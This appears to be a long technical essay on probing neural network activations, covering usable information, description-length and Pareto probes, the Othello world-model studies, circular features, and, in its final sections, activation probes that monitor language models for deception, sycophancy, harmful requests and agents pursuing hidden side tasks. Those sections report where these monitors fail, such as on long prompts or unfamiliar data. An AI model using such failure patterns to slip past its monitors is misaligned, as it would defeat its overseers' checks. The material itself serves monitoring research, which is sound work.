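*H_V*(*Y*|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that the input makes possible:

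*I_V*(*X*→*Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*|∅) − *H_V*(*Y*|*X*)

The family must also let its members ignore the input, for example by setting weights to zero. This guarantees that usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. If *V* contains linear predictors that output a bell curve of fixed width, usable information is the variance that a linear regression explains, so some familiar scores already measure usable information for a particular family.

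The data-processing inequality fails for usable information because the limit applies only to the predictor, not to earlier processing of the data. For example, a language classifier can extract almost nothing about a text's topic from an encrypted version. Once someone decrypts the text, the same classifier can identify the topic, although decryption added no information in Shannon's sense. Xu and colleagues see representation learning in the same way, with a network transforming the raw input in ways that a simple classifier could not.

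Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, find the same puzzle in training data. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone, yet Shannon's theory implies that it gained almost no information by doing so. They too resolve the puzzle by limiting the observer's computation.

Usable information is also easier to estimate in practice than Shannon information, especially for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, though it is larger for more complex families.

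### XOR in bits

Suppose the four activations of the network with two stored bits are equally likely and *Y* is *a* XOR *b*. The two answers are equally common, so *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. The activation determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is also 1 bit.

Now let *V* be the logistic regressions. Each computes a score *s* = *w₁a* + *w₂b* + *t* and outputs the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) that the answer is 1. For any weights, the scores on (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the scores on (1,0) and (0,1). The loss on a single point is log₂(1 + e^*s*) when the right answer is 0 and log₂(1 + e^(−*s*)) when it is 1. Both are the same convex function of the exponent, so the average loss over the four points is at least the loss at the average exponent. That average is zero because the two sums are equal and enter with opposite signs, so the loss is at least log₂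 2, or 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero reaches this minimum, with an output of 50% on every input. The usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Yet the same family can still reach 75% accuracy. With *w₁* = *w₂* = 2 and *t* = −1, a logistic regression gives the correct answer a probability of 73% on three points and 5% on (1,1). Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing. Scaling all three parameters down by the same factor keeps the accuracy at 75% and brings the loss down towards 1 bit, but never below it.

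So the same family on the same activations extracts none of the possible improvement over chance when scored by log loss, and half of it when scored by accuracy. Rankings by accuracy and by log loss can also differ in real experiments, because log loss, unlike accuracy, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Suppose a later layer computes XOR and stores it in a third coordinate.

| Activation | Mutual information | Usable by logistic regression | Usable with one hidden layer | Best linear accuracy |
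|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 75% |
| (*a*, *b*, *a* XOR *b*) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

Only the columns for linear predictors show that the network has computed something. Predictors with a hidden layer can already do this computation themselves, so their columns don't show it, and mutual information doesn't show it for the same reason.

### Limiting the data instead of the family

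A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the argument in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They point out that mutual information assumes someone who knows the true probabilities, which no probe does. Their "Bayesian mutual information" is how much the activation reduces a learner's log loss after the learner has seen a given number of labelled examples. Processing the activation can increase this quantity, which can also be negative. When examples were scarce, vectors from BERT and similar models made predictions of English dependency labels worse than label frequencies alone did, because the learner overfitted the long vectors. The shorter fastText vectors already improved predictions with that few examples.

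Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to restrict probes to linear ones and prefer to limit the data. But their measure still depends on the learner's model family. As the number of examples grows, it approaches Shannon information if the family contains the true distribution, and V-information if it doesn't.

### Conditional probing

John Hewitt, who had proposed control tasks with Liang, used the idea of usable information to reply to Pimentel. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that if mutual information makes probing pointless, then the goal of probing was never to estimate mutual information. They note that a list giving every sentence its own serial number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT does, though nobody would call the two equally useful.

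They then use the theory to correct a common baseline comparison, in which researchers subtract the score of a probe on plain word vectors from the score of a probe on the activation. An activation might record the part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this activation does worse than one on word vectors. The subtraction then gives a negative result, even though the activation holds the part-of-speech information that depends on context.

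Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the word vector *B* joined to the activation *X*, the other receives *B* joined to a row of zeros, and the difference in log loss estimates

*I_V*(*X*→*Y*|*B*) = *H_V*(*Y*|*B*) − *H_V*(*Y*|*B*,*X*)

The activation no longer loses credit for lacking information that the word vector already supplies. With unlimited probes, conditioning and subtraction would give the same result, because the activation contains the word's identity anyway. For that reason, Pimentel and colleagues' information gain is in theory a conditional quantity, but they computed it by subtraction, so it could come out negative.

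Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes with a softmax output, the many-class version of logistic regression. For ELMo they found the following, in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
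| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, the gap between the layers halves, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. So much of the first layer's apparent advantage came from word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. But the first layer stays slightly ahead, whereas selectivity had put the second layer clearly ahead. The reversal therefore depended on the control. (The conditional figure should never be lower than the subtracted one, since the extra input can't hurt an ideal probe. The sentiment result for layer 1 breaks this rule by 0.01 bits, which gives an idea of the estimation error.)

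In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, information about part of speech appears to decay in the later layers when measured by subtraction. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the word vectors decays, while the rest persists much deeper into the network. Conditioning also narrowed the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

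A conditional score still lacks an upper reference point. Garg found that the score halved when the data shifted, while the probe's position between floor and ceiling did not.

### The family is part of the claim

Much of the dispute disappears once the family of probes is specified. Pimentel and colleagues are right that if a probe can be any function, every network that preserves the sentence has the same score. Hewitt and Liang were asking about small families, for which scores differ between networks and layers. The claim "ELMo encodes part of speech" doesn't specify which it means. A complete version would be that softmax-linear probes can extract 0.22 bits about coarse part of speech from ELMo's first layer, beyond what they can extract from its word vectors. Because this version specifies the family, score and baseline, another researcher could show it to be wrong.

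Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property, and they don't recommend a correct family. An earlier probe, for example, tested whether distances in a sentence's grammatical tree appear as squared distances between activations after a linear transformation. Success with such a narrow family is informative because it is surprising. An MLP with thousands of hidden units tests hardly any hypothesis, so its success is little evidence of how the network stores the property.

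*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) allows nonlinear probes and examines which families of them are principled. Two networks can perform the same computation with their activations in different coordinates, so the paper requires a family to be stable under those changes of coordinates. Researchers could instead match the probe to the network's own components. Either way, researchers need a reason for their choice from outside the theory of usable information, because usable information is equally well defined for every family.

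## Can the effort of extraction be counted in the score?

Researchers can allow a large probe and lower its score according to how much it has to learn, instead of limiting its size in advance. A probe that needs thousands of examples to identify part of speech then scores worse than one that needs fifty, even if both end up equally accurate. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort by treating probing as data compression.

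### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose Alice has some activations and the correct label for each, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With *K* possible labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ *K* bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 parts of speech. If both have the same trained probe, each label takes only as many bits as the probe's log loss on it. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice also has to get it to him. The codelength, or description length, counts the bits for both the labels and the probe.

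The online code conveys the probe without ever sending its weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends a first block of labels at log₂ *K* bits each.
3. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure, so they get identical probes.
4. Alice uses this probe to send the next block and pays its log loss.
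5. They train again on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If the first block has *t*₁ labels and *p_i* is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks, the total is

*L*_online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p_i*(labels in block *i* + 1)

Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubles with each further block.

As an invented example, take 1,000 binary labels in three blocks and two probes that end up equally accurate.

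| Labels | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| Next 300 | 300 × 0.5 = 150 bits | 300 × 0.9 = 270 bits |
| Last 600 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits |
| Total | 310 bits | 430 bits |

With either probe, Alice sends far fewer than the 1,000 bits she would need without one. She sends 120 more bits with probe B than with the other probe because B had learned very little from the first 100 labels.

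Voita and Titov also split the online codelength into a part for the data and a part for the model. The data part is the total loss over all the labels of the final probe, which is trained on the full dataset. If that loss is 0.1 bits per label for both probes, the data part is 100 bits, which leaves a model part of 210 bits for model A and 330 for model B. This split was a heuristic, since the bits Alice sends encode only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since given it some support in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, where they prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the model part is, on average, at least as long as a description of the trained weights.

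In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. She and Bob agree on a prior distribution *α* over the weights, and she describes the trained probe with a second distribution *β*, which is broad for weights whose exact value hardly matters. The code length is KL(*β* ‖ *α*) plus the expected log loss, so imprecise weights add little to it. Voita and Titov chose a prior that switches off unnecessary units, so the result also shows how large a probe the task needed.

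### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Codelengths are in kilobits, and layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context.

| Activations | Accuracy, real / control | Online code, real / control | Variational code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
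| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word vector identifies the word, which determines its random tag, but the real tag sometimes depends on context that the vector doesn't contain. The random tags still have a much longer code, because the probe has to learn them word by word. The variational probe for random tags was also larger at layer 1, where it kept 272 and 260 units in its hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real tags.

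Codelength on the real tags ranks layer 1 above layer 2, as conditional probing did. But the difference between the control and real codelengths is 419 kilobits at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2, which favours layer 2, as selectivity did. So even when the score is in bits, the ranking of the layers depends on whether the score includes a comparison with the control.

Voita and Titov say their results are stable across probe designs, so nobody has to search for the right one. They tried ten designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, the online code for real tags was 163 to 173 kilobits long and always shorter than the code for random tags, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten designs. The code for random tags varied more, from 275 to 438 kilobits, and was longest for the narrowest probes. So the order of the two tasks is stable, but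 the gap between them depends on the probe. Codelength was also more reliable for comparing layers 1 and 2, whose order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

Codelength also separates trained networks from untrained ones. On another part-of-speech dataset, probes on layer 1 scored 97.8% with trained ELMo and 95.7% with an ELMo whose weights above the word vectors were random. The online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively. The accuracy gap looks small partly because of the scale, since the error rate nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. The reversal at layer 0 is better evidence for codelength, because no change of scale could produce it.

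The two codes mostly agree. An exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For layer 2, the online code is shorter with the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65 with the untrained one), but the variational code is slightly shorter with the untrained network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 with the trained one).

Some later work combines codelength with a control that can't test for memorisation. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) replaces the real labels with uniformly random ones, on the expectation that a good probe won't compress them. But no probe, good or bad, can be expected to compress labels drawn separately for each example.

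### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Codelength adds fit and effort together. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) keeps them separate and shows that either one alone gives silly results. If only accuracy counts, the earlier problem returns, and all networks that preserve the sentence score the same. If only simplicity counts, the best representation is a bare list of word identities, because a very simple probe can use little besides the word itself, and the word is easiest to read from one-hot vectors.

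They measure a probe's complexity in several ways. For a linear probe, which is a matrix of weights, one measure is rank, the number of independent directions in the activation that the probe uses. Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a smoother version of rank that a researcher can penalise during training. For MLPs, they measure the capacity to memorise by shuffling the training labels, training a probe of the same design, and recording its accuracy on those same training examples. Another version also shuffles the words, so that the probe can't use sentence structure to help it memorise. Unlike a control task, shuffling the labels breaks the link between a word and its label, so the probe has to memorise individual occurrences.

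For each language, task and representation, they trained 50 MLPs of varying depth and width and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve that shows the highest accuracy reached at each level of complexity. The area under the curve, or Pareto hypervolume, is large if simple probes are accurate. The table gives this area for BERT and for fastText's fixed word vectors, with label memorisation as the measure of complexity.

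| Language | Part of speech, BERT / fastText | Dependency labels, BERT / fastText | Full parsing, BERT / fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

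On part of speech, BERT is never more than 0.04 ahead. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to how easy the task is. A lookup table built from the training data already gets 86% of the English tags right, compared with 68% of the dependency labels. This leaves little room for context to improve the score. Simple probes also do almost as well as complex ones, so there is hardly any trade-off to plot.

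Parsing is harder because, for each word, the probe has to choose the word it depends on from the whole sentence. The part of the parser that processes context was removed, so any information about context had to come from the activations. BERT's lead grew to at least 0.10 in Basque, English and Finnish. It stayed small in Turkish, and in Marathi BERT was slightly behind, so a harder task doesn't always produce a clear gap between the representations.

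The area also depends on the scale used for complexity. The nuclear norm, for instance, has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues had to cut it off at 400. They advise against reporting the area without the curve.

### The ranking can change with the amount of data

Suppose Alice has 9,000 more labels to send in the invented example, and each extra label takes 0.1 bits with either probe. The totals become 1,210 bits for probe A and 1,330 bits for probe B. Probe B's total was 39% higher than probe A's and is now only 10% higher, although the activations have not changed.

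More data can reverse the ranking of two representations. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that extends XOR to many bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of certain bits in a string of length *d* are 1. One representation is the label with random errors, say 10% of the time, and the other is the raw string. A probe on the noisy label reaches 90% accuracy after very few examples and never improves. A suitable probe on the raw string needs somewhat more than *d* examples to identify which bits matter, but is then always right. The noisy label therefore has the shorter code on a small dataset but the longer code on a large one.

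The same happens with ELMo. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 words, layer 1's code was much shorter than layer 0's, at 52,649 against 92,403.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss *ε* and count only the loss above it. If *L*(*i*) is the probe's expected loss after *i* examples, the surplus description length is

SDL = Σ max(0, *L*(*i*) − *ε*)

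summed over an endless supply of examples. With a target of 0.1 bits, probe A's surplus is 100 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.4 = 210 bits and B's is 100 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.8 = 330 bits, however many labels follow. Their simpler measure, *ε* sample complexity, counts the examples needed to reach the target. In this example it is 400 for both probes, so it misses the difference between them.

If no probe reaches the target loss, the method gives only a lower bound on the surplus. With a dataset of 461 words, no probe on any ELMo layer had reached a loss of 0.1, so it was too early to rank the layers. With the large dataset, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1, 7,070 for layer 2 and more than 40,882 for layer 0.

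The score now depends on an arbitrary target. With a target of 0.5 bits, the invented probes A and B have surpluses of 50 and 170 bits, so B's surplus is more than three times A's instead of about one and a half times. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss on new examples as the target. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) instead subtracts the trained model's own loss on test data, which removes the need to pick a target.

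### Letting the data choose the probe

In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) choose among probe designs by their Bayesian evidence. This is the probability that a design gives to the correct labels, averaged over all its possible weights in proportion to their prior probability. The evidence is low for a design that is too simple, because none of its weights give the labels a high probability, and for one that is too flexible, because its probability is spread over the huge number of labelings it can fit. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength. Immer and colleagues find the best design for each representation, then compare the representations using those designs.

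The candidate probes were linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, compared on 28 tasks. For properties of words and word pairs, the evidence seldom favoured a linear probe, except on random vectors. The evidence was higher for fastText than for BERT on tense, and on every word-level property in Turkish. Even a linear probe could overfit when the penalty on its weights was too weak.

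They also report that random representations never beat pretrained ones, and present this as solving the problem Zhang and Bowman raised. But they draw a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, so their random representation contains no information. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM was hard to beat because it kept the words distinguishable.

In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) combined several probes in one online code. The code gives more weight to whichever probe predicts best at each stage, so it can use a simple probe for the early labels and a larger one later. The total code length includes the bits that switching adds. When they ranked image networks by accuracy instead, the rankings differed between probes.

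### Test words that the probe has already seen

When a probe scores similarly on trained and random networks, the dataset may be as much the cause as the probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 common probing datasets and found that many test items also appear in the training data. They trained ordinary probes on BERT, on RoBERTa and on versions of both with random weights, then removed the test items that a probe could answer from memory. On one part-of-speech dataset, the linear probe then scored 81.6% with BERT and 17.4% with random BERT. They conclude that repeated items explain much of the similarity between trained and random networks in earlier studies, and that codelength may be unnecessary on large datasets.

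Their own results only partly support this. The reported drops imply that the scores before filtering were about 97% and 62%, so the filter widened a gap that was already large. On a task of predicting whether two words are grammatically linked, the linear probe scored 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with random BERT even after filtering.

The filter is also harsher than its description suggests. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that 97% of the test words in a newspaper dataset appear in training with only one label. If so, a table of each word's most common tag should score at least 97%, but Zhang and Bowman's table scored 89.9% on newspaper text. The filter probably removed every test word that appeared with the same tag anywhere in training. The remaining words would then be ones that memorization would mislabel, so the filter itself would lower the random network's score.

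Ray Choudhury and Kalra also object to codelength on theoretical grounds. For a simple probe with *p* weights and a large number *n* of examples, the cost of the model is roughly (*p*/2) log *n*, which doesn't depend on the activations, so a trained and a random network would have the same model cost. However, the formula doesn't depend on the labels either, and Voita and Titov found a model cost several times higher for random tags than for real ones. Their probes were MLPs, to which the approximation may not apply. Ray Choudhury and Kalra add that they don't intend a general criticism of the method.

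### What the code leaves free

The variational code depends on the prior, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. Finzi and colleagues note that a description of the same model can be short in one code and very long in another. The data do not determine which code to use.

The online code needs no explicit prior over weights, but according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), it assumes that Alice and Bob both know the learning algorithm before the first label is sent, including the architecture, optimiser and initialisation method. This shared knowledge adds nothing to the codelength, so changing the optimiser can change the score of the same activations.

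Codelength also leaves out the probe's starting weights. These are random in Voita and Titov's experiments, but the mathematics would work equally well if Alice and Bob began with a probe already trained to tag parts of speech from the same activations. That probe would need few further labels, and the code would be very short, because codelength counts only what a grader learns from the labels it is given, not what it learned earlier. This makes little difference for a freshly initialised probe, but a language model that grades explanations gets most of its knowledge from earlier training.

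## When does a weak probe miss structure that is there?

Control tasks and codelengths mainly help researchers avoid attributing to a network what the probe itself learned. They help less with the opposite error, missing structure that the network does have. The best-known example of this error comes from a network that learned a board game.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the board from that list requires tracking every flip.

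In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT network to continue lists of Othello moves, using 20 million random legal games. The network never saw a board or the rules. Its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. The rate was still 0.02% when they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not simply memorised games.

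Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activation. Linear probes did only 5 to 7 points better on the trained network than on an untrained one. MLP probes with one hidden layer did far better than linear probes on the trained network but not on the untrained one, so the probes themselves were very unlikely to be computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

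A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to linear probes but relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers, in percent. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues, untrained network | Li and colleagues, trained network | Nanda and colleagues, trained network |
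|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 26.7 | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 25.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | – | – | 0.4 |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the MLP. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, with an error of 9.2% at the first layer and 0.5% at the last. It also explains why the network might use these labels. To find a legal move, a player needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's.

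The two-bit example shows why the linear probe failed on the old labels. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. This rule is the reverse of XOR, and no weighted sum can fit it. If the network stores "mine" along one direction and "black to move" along another, a probe with a hidden layer can combine them to get the disc's colour, but a linear probe can't.

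The linear probes' error rates fit this account. Always guessing "empty" is wrong for about 47% of squares, so about 47% of squares hold a disc. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would get about 23.5% of squares wrong. The linear probes got 20 to 25% wrong, so they had evidently learned which squares were empty and almost nothing about colour.

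The first study's results could therefore lead to both mistakes. The linear probe missed the network's linear representation of the board. The MLP's success suggested that the network represents colours, but the MLP may have computed them itself in one last step. The untrained baseline couldn't reveal that step, because the step only works on a network that has already tracked the discs.

The evidence for "mine" and "yours" includes more than probes. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the list, that attend only to one player's moves. Changing activations along the probe's directions also changed the predicted moves as expected. The weak point is the untrained baseline, which gives no useful comparison because the probe was poor. Their linear probe on an untrained network was right only 34 to 37% of the time, while always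 answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time.

### Wording and capacity can replace each other

A researcher can put the XOR in the probe, by adding a hidden layer, or in the labels, by using "mine" instead of "black". A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence only against that pairing of property and probe family, and a linear probe may succeed once the property is described better.

There may be no neutral way to describe a representation as linear or non-linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron holding the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

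The freedom to reword a property is a kind of capacity, though, and fidelity scores don't measure it. A linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 labelings of the two-bit square, so someone who kept rewording the property until the probe succeeded would soon find a version that worked. This matters little for Othello, where a single rewording with an obvious rationale worked across the whole board in new games, but it would matter more for a vague property such as "deception", which researchers can define in dozens of ways.

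Even the reworded probes become less accurate towards the end of a game. At that stage, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probes get the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may stop computing the full board, or may use a different method because it can't track the board well. The network may instead still track the board in a form that these probes also miss.

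### Features that need more than one direction

A probe that looks for a single direction can also miss structure that lies in a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for such structure in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary, and grouped similar directions. In some groups, the activations for the days of the week lay in order around a circle. So did the activations for the months and, in GPT-2, those for the years of the twentieth century.

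Any two separate features span a plane, so being two-dimensional is not enough to make a feature interesting. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. A circle passes this test, but a plane that held latitude and longitude as independent quantities would fail it.

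Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle and a probe measures only how far each lies in Monday's direction. From Monday to Sunday, the values are 1.00, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62. The probe can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A slightly different direction would separate them, but no direction can put every day next to both its neighbours, because the first and last days on a line have only one neighbour each.

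A linear probe can still recover the circle. The "circular probe" of Engels and colleagues is a linear map with two outputs, trained to give (cos 2π*α*/7, sin 2π*α*/7) for day number *α*. An ordinary linear probe with one weighted sum per day could also name every day correctly, because each day is the furthest point in its own direction. But it would miss the structure despite its perfect accuracy, because naming the days correctly doesn't show that they form a circle.

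It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of directions from GPT-2 by how irreducible they looked, and the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few others that they could interpret, and they don't know why. Finding a circle also doesn't show that the network uses it. GPT-2 has a circle for the days of the week but solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B solved 31.

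Later work has questioned whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation towards Monday and "very late" towards Wednesday, as if the circle recorded time within the day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the preceding words mostly moved all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of those words, the activations formed seven clusters.

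Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, one for each day of the week, that happen to lie in a circle. Anyone can draw a smooth curve through seven points, so the stretches between the days may come entirely from the researcher's curve, which would again be false credit. However, days of the week are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for something continuous, such as colour.

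### Detectors can use more capacity

Many recent probes are instead meant to detect deception or harmful requests while a language model is running. They need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. A detector needs to be accurate on the data it will be used on, and it doesn't matter whether the network or the probe does the last step of the computation. Li and colleagues' MLP would have suited someone who only wanted to know where the black discs were, but its score would be poor support for the claim that the network represents colours.

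Extra capacity is worth having in a detector if it still helps on data unlike the training data. Most studies measure this with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe's accuracy on data like its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy on other data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), some probes for harmful requests were 98.8 to 100% accurate on such data, but between 0 and 42% accurate on harmful requests from two other collections. Linear probes can also mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they worked about equally well on later versions of the same model, but flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

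*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares five probes on Llama-3.1-8B. One task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had the highest AUROC on familiar data, at 0.996 against 0.993 for a plain linear probe averaged over tokens. On real conversations, the plain probe scored higher than the attention probe, at 0.774 against 0.755. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the best probe on new data was the simplest of the five, which uses the difference between two class averages at the last token.

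The attention probe may have overfitted slightly because of its extra capacity, but the difference between the training and test data mattered much more than the choice of probe. For deception, three of the five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on familiar data, but none scored above 0.706 on a set of role-playing scenarios.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared six ways of combining tokens on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Attention did best overall on new data, but only slightly better than simple averaging, which did best when training data were scarce. The attention probe was far from reliable enough to use alone. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

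### Reading more tokens is different from adding layers

Attention probes and linear probes differ both in what they can compute and in which tokens they rely on. These two differences are easy to confuse, as results from Google DeepMind show. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mostly on short prompts and tested on several kinds of new data, including very long prompts. Their overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

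| Probe | Overall error | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 8.63% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way, and differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. When the probe averages over a very long prompt, a few suspicious tokens hardly affect the result, whereas taking the highest running average picks them out. Averaging had therefore hidden a linear signal in the activations, so the linear probe's 99% miss rate was not evidence that the signal was absent. Recovering it produced many more false alarms.

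More probe capacity alone did not solve this problem, since the attention probe still missed 88% until it was trained on long prompts. In another design, which relies on the highest-scoring tokens, a version with 20 parallel scorers flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 8% for the standard version. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, but a probe design found by Google's automated search system came close (2.53%) after training only on short prompts.

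The largest comparison is *Telling FIBS* (2026), in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on 152,980 transcripts. About half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on AI agents that sometimes pursued a hidden side task. On most of the larger models, all four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. But on Kimi K3, a linear probe scored 0.89, an MLP scored 0.94, and the two designs that read many tokens scored 0.98.

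The linear probe and the MLP read the same single token, so the 0.05 difference between them is the best estimate of how much the added capacity helped. The other 0.04 may come from the additional tokens. Detection was still improving at the full training set size, so with this much varied data the stronger probes showed no sign of the overfitting that hurts them on small datasets.

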